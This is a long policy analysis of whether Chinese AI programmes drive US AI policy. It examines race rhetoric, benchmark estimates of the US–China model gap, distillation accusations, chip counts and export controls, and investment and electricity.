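# Do Chinese and other foreign AI programmes drive US AI policy?

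## What would it mean for foreign AI programmes to drive US policy?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and American politicians have described the two countries as being in a race since at least 2016. They invoke this race when debating chip exports, power plants, copyright and state law, and most of all when deciding whether the government should restrain AI companies. Officials who invoke it usually argue that the United States must not slow or restrict AI, because a rival would take the lead (the "race argument"). Some critics reply that China is not in that race. Others say that Washington would have chosen the same policies anyway.

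Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that Congress could not halt AI development because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). President Trump had given the same reason two days earlier (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). However, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke had written in The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI" (*China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, 2025). They argued that American companies are racing each other and use the prospect of a Chinese victory to justify it.

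Both statements could be true. Johnson spoke of an edge, and a country can lose its edge to a rival with different aims. He also cited China as a reason to oppose one measure, a moratorium, and in the same remarks favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers. The researchers' claim is a year older and now less certain. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, consulted a dozen specialists and found that the old certainty that China was not interested in AGI was weakening, partly because of a leaked transcript in which the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek committed himself to building it.

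### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. People often blur the two, but the difference matters particularly for China. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) gave the impression in November 2026 that Chinese companies were coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests wide use more than a historic threshold. It is also unclear whether anyone would notice when AI crossed that threshold. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that no switch will flip when AGI arrives, and that a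 form of it arguably already exists.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Building one takes a great deal of compute, which is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The controls discussed here mainly cover AI chips and the machines that make them, so Washington can use them to limit a rival's compute.

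### A short chronology

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing to China back to 2017. Its argument is not independent of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, because it draws on a paper that he and others wrote with the article's author, but the main dates are not in dispute.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.
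- 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI warns that the country is unprepared and recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips, a month before OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model on the day that Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".
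- September 2026: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls for a slowdown; Trump answers that he wants to stay ahead of China.

### Driver, belief and justification

"China drives US AI policy" can mean that foreign programmes cause the policy, that American beliefs about those programmes cause it, or that Americans cite those programmes to support policies they want for other reasons.

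A foreign development drives a US policy if the policy would have been different without it. This normally requires that the development shape what American officials believe about the rival, and that those beliefs shape what they do. The claim that beliefs about foreign programmes drive policy requires only the second condition, since officials might sincerely fear a Chinese crash programme that does not exist and act on that fear. A justification, by contrast, is a reason someone gives for a policy that the government would have adopted anyway. The belief may be sincere and even correct, but the decision does not depend on it.

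Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report about a warning that Sam Altman of OpenAI gave to American intelligence officials in 2017. Altman said that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way, and he asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could match it. One of the officials came to see the story as a sales pitch. If the officials had believed it and provided the money, US policy would have changed because of a programme for which they had no good evidence. Writing in The Wire China eight years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still saw no sign of major Chinese investment in such a project.

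Edelman thinks justification is the more common case. He told Brookings that the race looks like a "rationalization of policy" on the American side, and he did not think it motivated most of what Washington does. He accepted that some people in both countries truly see a race, and thought the idea had deeper roots in Chinese politics than in American politics. His experience inside the government gives his judgement some weight, but he was speaking about policy in general, so it does not establish what drove any particular decision.

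A justification can also affect policy when the person offering it has other motives. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Suppose a company wants a law for commercial reasons and persuades a few hesitant legislators by pointing to China. If the law would have failed without their votes, their belief about China changed the outcome. Whether foreign AI programmes drive policy should therefore be judged by what changed the decision, rather than by the sincerity of the person who proposed it.

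US policy and foreign AI programmes can also drive each other. Arbel and Tokson (2026) warn in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that belief in a race may produce one, because each country's defensive investment looks like a threat to the other and prompts it to respond. Kyle Chan, a China technology specialist at Brookings, says American chip controls slow Chinese laboratories in the near term but have also pushed Chinese policymakers to commit further to a self-reliant chip industry. A Chinese programme that American officials cite today may therefore be partly a result of US policy from a few years ago.

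### What counts as winning

When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported. He did not say what winning would mean. People in the debate use the word in at least four senses, and a fact about China can be alarming under one definition but nearly irrelevant under another.

| Meaning of "winning" | Foreign facts that matter most | Policy it tends to favour |
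|---|---|---|
| Reaching superintelligence first | Whether the rival is trying, how much compute it has, how far its best models trail | Speed at home, denial of chips abroad |
| Military advantage | What the rival's forces can use in war, including cyberattack | Secrecy, defence spending, strict controls |
| Market share | Price, quality and worldwide use of the rival's models and chips | Exports of American chips and models |
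| Adoption at home | How widely the rival's factories, hospitals and offices use AI | Cheap models, ample power, broad use across the economy |

The AI race has a finish line only if winning means being first. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a belief in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent strategic advantage. If that is true, a lead of a few months could be decisive. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The strongest argument for a lasting advantage is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and so compounds its lead. Arbel and Tokson answer that hardware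 and electricity would probably limit such growth. That is a forecast about a process nobody has yet seen run its course, and much of the disagreement about the race depends on it. There is also a practical question, raised in an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, of what the first country could do to secure a permanent advantage if the second arrived about six months later.

The military and commercial senses imply opposite policies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) compares them to racing for nuclear weapons and racing for oil, respectively. A government that expects to fight with AI keeps its best systems to itself, while one that hopes to gain wealth and influence from AI wants to sell it. A government can also mix the two strategies by granting allies conditional access and using AI exports to build a sphere of influence. David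 Sacks, then the White House AI czar, was plainly using the commercial sense when he defined winning as the world running on American technology rather than China's.

Which country is ahead can depend on the meaning chosen. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan said that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. He concluded that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered. But he expects China to make faster progress in robots and other physical uses of AI, where it has the suppliers and factories.

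### Four tests

Officials seldom say what they would have done in different circumstances, so claims about what caused a policy need indirect evidence. Four tests provide it, though none is conclusive alone: timing, the counterfactual, consistency, and response to new evidence.

Timing is the simplest test, because a policy that came before a foreign development cannot be a response to it. David Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI, but Transformer notes that Trump revoked it on the day R1 appeared, so the model can hardly have caused the decision. The race argument also predates China's 2017 national AI plan, which is often treated as its origin. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* reports that Senator Ted Cruz was already warning in autumn 2016 against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia. The test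 is weaker when governments act on forecasts, since a control meant to prevent a Chinese advance will naturally come before it. In such cases, the policy should be compared with what officials knew and expected at the time.

Evidence of who wanted a policy before China entered the argument, and why, can help show whether the US would have adopted it anyway. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was under scrutiny over the misuse of Facebook users' data, told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. A company in that position has reasons to resist regulation with or without a Chinese rival. The chip controls are a less clear case. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about China in particular, which leaves open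 how much of the policy would have survived without the focus on China. Earlier support for a measure also does not prove that it would have passed without China, because many groups want policies for years without getting them, and fear of China may be what finally gives them a majority.

Consistency concerns whether the policies that officials defend as necessary for the race are compatible with one another. Roll Call collected examples from congressional hearings in January 2026. One Republican cited the race to argue for more coal power, and another to argue for a bill that would let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Those two proposals are largely compatible, but positions on chips conflict. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the race to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China, while the administration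 was allowing some sales. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes a similar tension in 2025, when the administration had promised to win the race but let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China.

A contradiction of this sort does not prove bad faith. David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. That position is coherent if winning the race means gaining market share, but much harder to defend if it means reaching superintelligence first, since the chips give China computing power. Inconsistency counts most against the idea that the race drives policy when the same officials, using the same definition of winning, support measures that work against each other.

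The last test is whether US policy changes when estimates of the rival's progress change. Sacks once put China three to six months behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that China trails substantially, and Trump that the United States leads by a lot, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has insisted that the country cannot lose the "AI arms race". If officials conclude that America must hurry whether the gap is small or large, then the size of the gap is not driving policy.

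Someone who thinks the first country to reach superintelligence would permanently dominate the others may want maximum speed even if the chance of losing is small, and so may reasonably ignore changes in the estimated gap. But this argument applies only if winning means reaching superintelligence first, and it does not justify ignoring other evidence, especially about whether China is trying to build superintelligence and whether it has the means.

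## How far behind the United States are Chinese models?

Most tests from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some commentators argued in July that the lead had shrunk to weeks, while according to one headline in late November, it could grow to nine months. Much of the disagreement arises because evaluators test different things.

### Measuring the gap

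Researchers measure the capability gap in months or in points. The gap in months is the time from when a US model first reaches a score to when a Chinese model first matches it. The gap in points is the difference between the two countries' best scores on the same date.

DeepSeek's R1 illustrates both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single index. OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, scored 136.6. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 139.3, so a Chinese model matched o1-mini after just over four months. But OpenAI had released the full version of o1 in December, and it scored 142.7, so China was still about 3 points behind when R1 appeared. The scores have margins of error of roughly two points, so both the four-month lag and the 3-point gap are approximate.

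Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, R1's shortfall amounts to a little under three months of progress.

Epoch takes the best Chinese score on each day since 2023 and calculates how long ago the best US score was no higher. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag never fell below four months. It peaked at 14 months because no Chinese model beat GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

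### The estimates from 2026

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. CAISI uses a method from school testing, with models as the students and test problems as the exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the problem is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when θ equals δ. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, weighting each field equally, and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given problem.

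On this scale, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times better odds of solving a given problem. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Later evaluations covered models from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered general ability, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Barry, covered only cyberattack skills.

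| Chinese model | Evaluator | What it tested | US models at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | General ability | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | About 7 months |
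| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Barry | Cyber skill overall | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed, so this gap is a rough proxy for the one between the two countries.

The lowest estimates followed the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot on 16 July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reported that the model ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had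 caught up. However, third place is weaker evidence of a small gap than it sounds, because a ranking does not show how long ago the leading models passed the same level.

The gap looks even smaller when expressed as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had fallen to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Stanford's AI Index 2026 reportedly gave a gap of 2.7 percentage points.

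### Has the gap narrowed since R1?

R1 mattered technically because it reproduced the kind of reasoning that OpenAI had introduced with o1. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct ones. DeepSeek then published the method and the weights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, concedes in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that a Chinese developer had for the first time seemingly innovated ahead of most American companies, which had yet to replicate OpenAI's breakthrough in public. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek also used about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and R1 scored almost 14 points higher.

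In December 2025 the strongest Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch's index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. No Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the lag had grown to about eight months.

The gap narrowed again in 2026, at least when measured in months. CAISI estimated it at eight months in April and six in June. UK AISI had measured a gap in cyber skills of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but put it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2.

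The gap has narrowed less in points than in months. Epoch's average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 is 8 points, barely less than the roughly 9 points between Chinese and American models at the end of 2025. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, models would take about seven months to gain 8 points, but Epoch measured a lag of only four months. This is rough because the two comparisons differ somewhat, but the most likely explanation is that American models began improving faster and Chinese models sped up with them. That would leave Chinese models fewer months behind but about as far behind in ability.

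The gap is probably wider than when R1 appeared and narrower than at the end of 2025, but that may change. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

The measured gap has moved only modestly, but American officials have come to describe it very differently. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement published by NIST that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, pointing to GLM-5.3, wrote that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer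 and colleagues, 2026), the analysis they relied on, reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But even by their comparison the lag was five months, and by Barry's index it is six or seven.

### Why the estimates differ

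DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind American models, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. Developers choose which results to publish, but CAISI committed to a set of tests before it saw the results, and some of those tests were not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

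The usual explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known tests, or that the problems leak into the training data. But PortBench also requires sustained work on a whole program, so some of the difference may come from a real weakness at such tasks rather than inflated scores on other tests. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

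Easy tests also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 scored 99% in CAISI's test on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, and Mythos Preview scored almost the same, so neither had room to do much better. An average that includes many such tests will show a gap of only a few per cent even when one model is far more useful for difficult work.

Chinese models have often done worst on long tasks. CAISI found in late 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking fell behind even older American models at software and cyber tasks that require a model to act over many steps. Kimi K3 was much better, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, found that it still had this weakness. In a simulated attack on a company network that required 32 steps in order, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best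 American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable publicly released models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never built an exploit that let it run any code it chose on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. The assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber skills, but it suggests that China had not fully caught up.

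A buyer may still reasonably prefer the Chinese model. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that people comparing answers on the Arena ranking site ranked Kimi K3 above Opus 4.8, and that Kimi K3 cost 40% less. CAISI found a less consistent price advantage for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

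The largest uncertainty concerns models that companies do not release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders. In CAISI's tests, it achieved 57% of the available goals in building exploits, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Leaving it out therefore makes the American lead look smaller. In an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months without Mythos. The reply was that in a race towards self-improving AI, "the true number that matters is the best internally available model". That is right if a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. But public benchmarks cannot settle which country has the best internal model, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

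### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that wants to copy a rival's model can do it in four steps:

1. It writes a large set of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as repairing software or planning a long task.
2. It sends these prompts to the stronger model and saves the answers. If the rival forbids this, it can spread the requests over many accounts to avoid detection.
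3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model on the rest, adjusting the parameters so that the stronger model's answers become more probable.

Many companies do this openly with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A lab that is behind still needs a capable model to start from and compute to train it, but it avoids much of the trial and error that produced the good answers.

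### The accusations of 2026

According to the America First Policy Institute, xAI reported distillation attacks in 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did so in 2026. That April, the White House accused China of running such campaigns on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns*. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill the same month to identify and punish those responsible.

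DeepSeek had already been accused in 2025, when the House Select Committee on China called it "highly likely" that the company had used unlawful distillation to create its model. DeepSeek denied the central charge in exchanges with referees that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper in September 2025. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its web training data might include text written by AI. This reply concerned R1 and does not address the wider allegations of 2026.

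The two House committees went further in November, writing that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. They concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted this way, and added that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

The evidence that distillation happened is stronger than the evidence that it explains much of China's progress. American companies can see who uses their models and what they ask, so they are well placed to detect suspicious accounts, but account records show only that someone collected answers. Measuring how much those answers improved a Chinese model would require training it with and without them, or at least knowing what else went into the training. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb,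 DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, but these firms could mainly explain why Americans adopt Chinese models. The committees also consulted American AI developers, which have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and received classified briefings that outsiders cannot assess.

### If Chinese progress depends on American models

If the committees are at least partly right, faster American development also helps Chinese companies, because each new American model that the public can use gives them a better source to copy. American companies could therefore protect their lead by guarding access to their models as well as by building faster. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would lose some of the help that has let them keep up. The gap might well still narrow, because Chinese companies could improve by their own methods, but it would be a mistake to assume that they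 would keep improving at their recent pace.

Distillation may also leave a follower with uneven abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results in cyberattack. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards that block many such requests, which leaves less to copy. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 fits this explanation less well. It came close to the cyber skills of Mythos Preview within months, although Anthropic had never made that model generally available. Z.ai may have learned from other American models, but it may also have developed these skills largely by itself.

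Chinese companies can clearly stay within months of the American frontier. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025. A Chinese company that only wanted to sell cheap, capable models would try to stay close behind the American companies, and so would a national programme to build superintelligence first. The size of the gap is therefore evidence of what Chinese developers can do, but very little evidence of which goal they are pursuing.

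## How much do chips, money and power limit what China can build?

Chinese AI companies have too few advanced chips and much less money than their American rivals, but plenty of electricity. The chip shortage matters most. It may be preventing a Chinese attempt to build superintelligence. It may also explain why Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models and wide adoption. If so, their priorities could change once they had enough chips.

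### What compute is for

Developers need compute to train models, run experiments and serve users. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the compute needed to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A company whose supply of compute stays flat will soon be unable to train frontier models.

Before a large training run, researchers try many ideas on smaller models, and most fail. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, argues that companies with more compute can run more of these experiments and so discover more ways to save compute. If so, efficiency cannot fully replace chips. Chinese companies have still found important ways to use less compute. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* mentions mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each word, and the sparse attention in DeepSeek's V3.2, which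 lets the model skip much of the earlier text.

Models also use compute every time they answer a question, so a company with too few chips must choose between earning money from its current model and training the next one.

### Shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The think tank IFP gives a similar American share of roughly 75%. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited earlier Epoch AI estimates of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China, but the methods may differ, so China's share has not necessarily fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that its data on China cover only verified computing systems and so give a lower bound.

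Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, a sevenfold difference equals a little over two years of growth, yet Chinese models trail by only four to eight months on most tests. Distillation and efficient design probably explain part of this mismatch. Another reason is that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI found, so national totals exaggerate the difference in what the leading laboratories can use.

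### Counting China's chips

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit to add up China's supply from every source.

| Source of supply | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
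| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for Chinese-made chips is the number of chips multiplied by their speed relative to an H100. China had acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B, at about 0.34 times the speed of an H100, which makes 202,000 H100-equivalents. It had also acquired 650,000 of the newer 910C, at about 0.77 times the speed, which makes 499,000. Chips from Alibaba, Cambricon and other makers add about 203,000.

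Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the export controls. By the same calculation, these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their value, because the H20 has unusually fast memory and may run models for users better than an H100 does.

ChinaTalk puts the world total at 20 million, so China has access to about 14% of it. Without the rented capacity, China's share is 9%, close to Epoch AI's 10%. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence. A second ChinaTalk estimate is a better check. It is based on the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and it gives nearly the same total for China.

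Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By then, prosecutors and journalists had alleged the diversion of almost 300,000, about half of them in a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI discounted allegations that might prove false and assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave an estimate of about 530,000. It made a second estimate, of about 700,000, by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers in China by their likely sales. Trade data provide some support, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Using Epoch AI's median would raise ChinaTalk's total to about 3 million.

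Rented capacity is the largest source and the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use it for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. But a company can run the whole job inside one foreign data centre, so distance from its engineers should matter little. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent said losing access to advanced compute could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model.

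Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres abroad that use controlled American chips need a licence to supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also requires licences for advanced chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Perfect enforcement would deprive Chinese companies of over a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. They would lose even more in future growth. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had projected that their overseas capacity would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

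### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Anthropic's essay cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate comes from McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who argues for keeping export controls. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it favours tighter controls and competes with Chinese companies.

Both figures, however, come from a scenario deliberately generous to Huawei. It assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, while Nvidia makes 6.75 million and then about 10 million much faster ones. McGuire's median scenario halves Huawei's production, so the total computing power of its chips is less than 3% of Nvidia's and falls to 1% by 2027.

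Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, as the generous scenario assumed. The median scenario assumed 400,000. The US Commerce Department underestimated Huawei, forecasting only 200,000, although much of the company's output depended on foreign parts that it had stockpiled or smuggled.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are nearly seven times as fast on average, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's total. Epoch AI's independent calculation therefore supports the figure for 2026, though its chip estimates are lower for both companies.

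Huawei is limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million Huawei chips use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, which suits only some parts of serving a model. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

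SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. This is consistent with Epoch AI's more pessimistic estimate, because a finished chip also needs memory. It implies that Huawei could expand quickly if China solved its memory problem.

Epoch AI tested that possibility with an optimistic scenario in which China's memory production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could obtain at home in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

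Huawei compares somewhat better on memory speed, which often matters more for serving users. On that measure, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also links many more chips into one system. A system due in late 2026 links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But links between distant chips in a system this large can become congested, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

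Both countries have chip suppliers besides Huawei and Nvidia. By ChinaTalk's count, companies other than Huawei supply over a fifth of China's domestic compute. Nvidia's sales include chips for customers around the world, but they leave out chips from other US designers. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice what Huawei will probably make all year.

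### Money and electricity

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026. That averages roughly $160 billion each, around nine times the about $18 billion a year that Alibaba plans to spend. Across the industry, McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and Goldman Sachs expected this to reach nine times by 2027.

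Private investment is even more unequal. The United States spends 23 times as much as China, according to Stanford's AI Index as reported by The Next Web (2026). That comparison leaves out Chinese state funding, which Anthropic puts at tens of billions of dollars for AI and semiconductors. Even this would be a small fraction of what the four American companies planned to spend in a single year. Chinese companies also have less revenue to reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

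Low spending is partly due to the chip shortage. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies invest little because they cannot buy enough chips to fill large data centres. In response to the November rule, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres, which suggests that money was not the only thing holding it back. More state funding would therefore do little in the short term unless China could use it to get more chips.

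Electricity is much less of a problem in China than in the United States. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. China also keeps 80–100% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15% extra.

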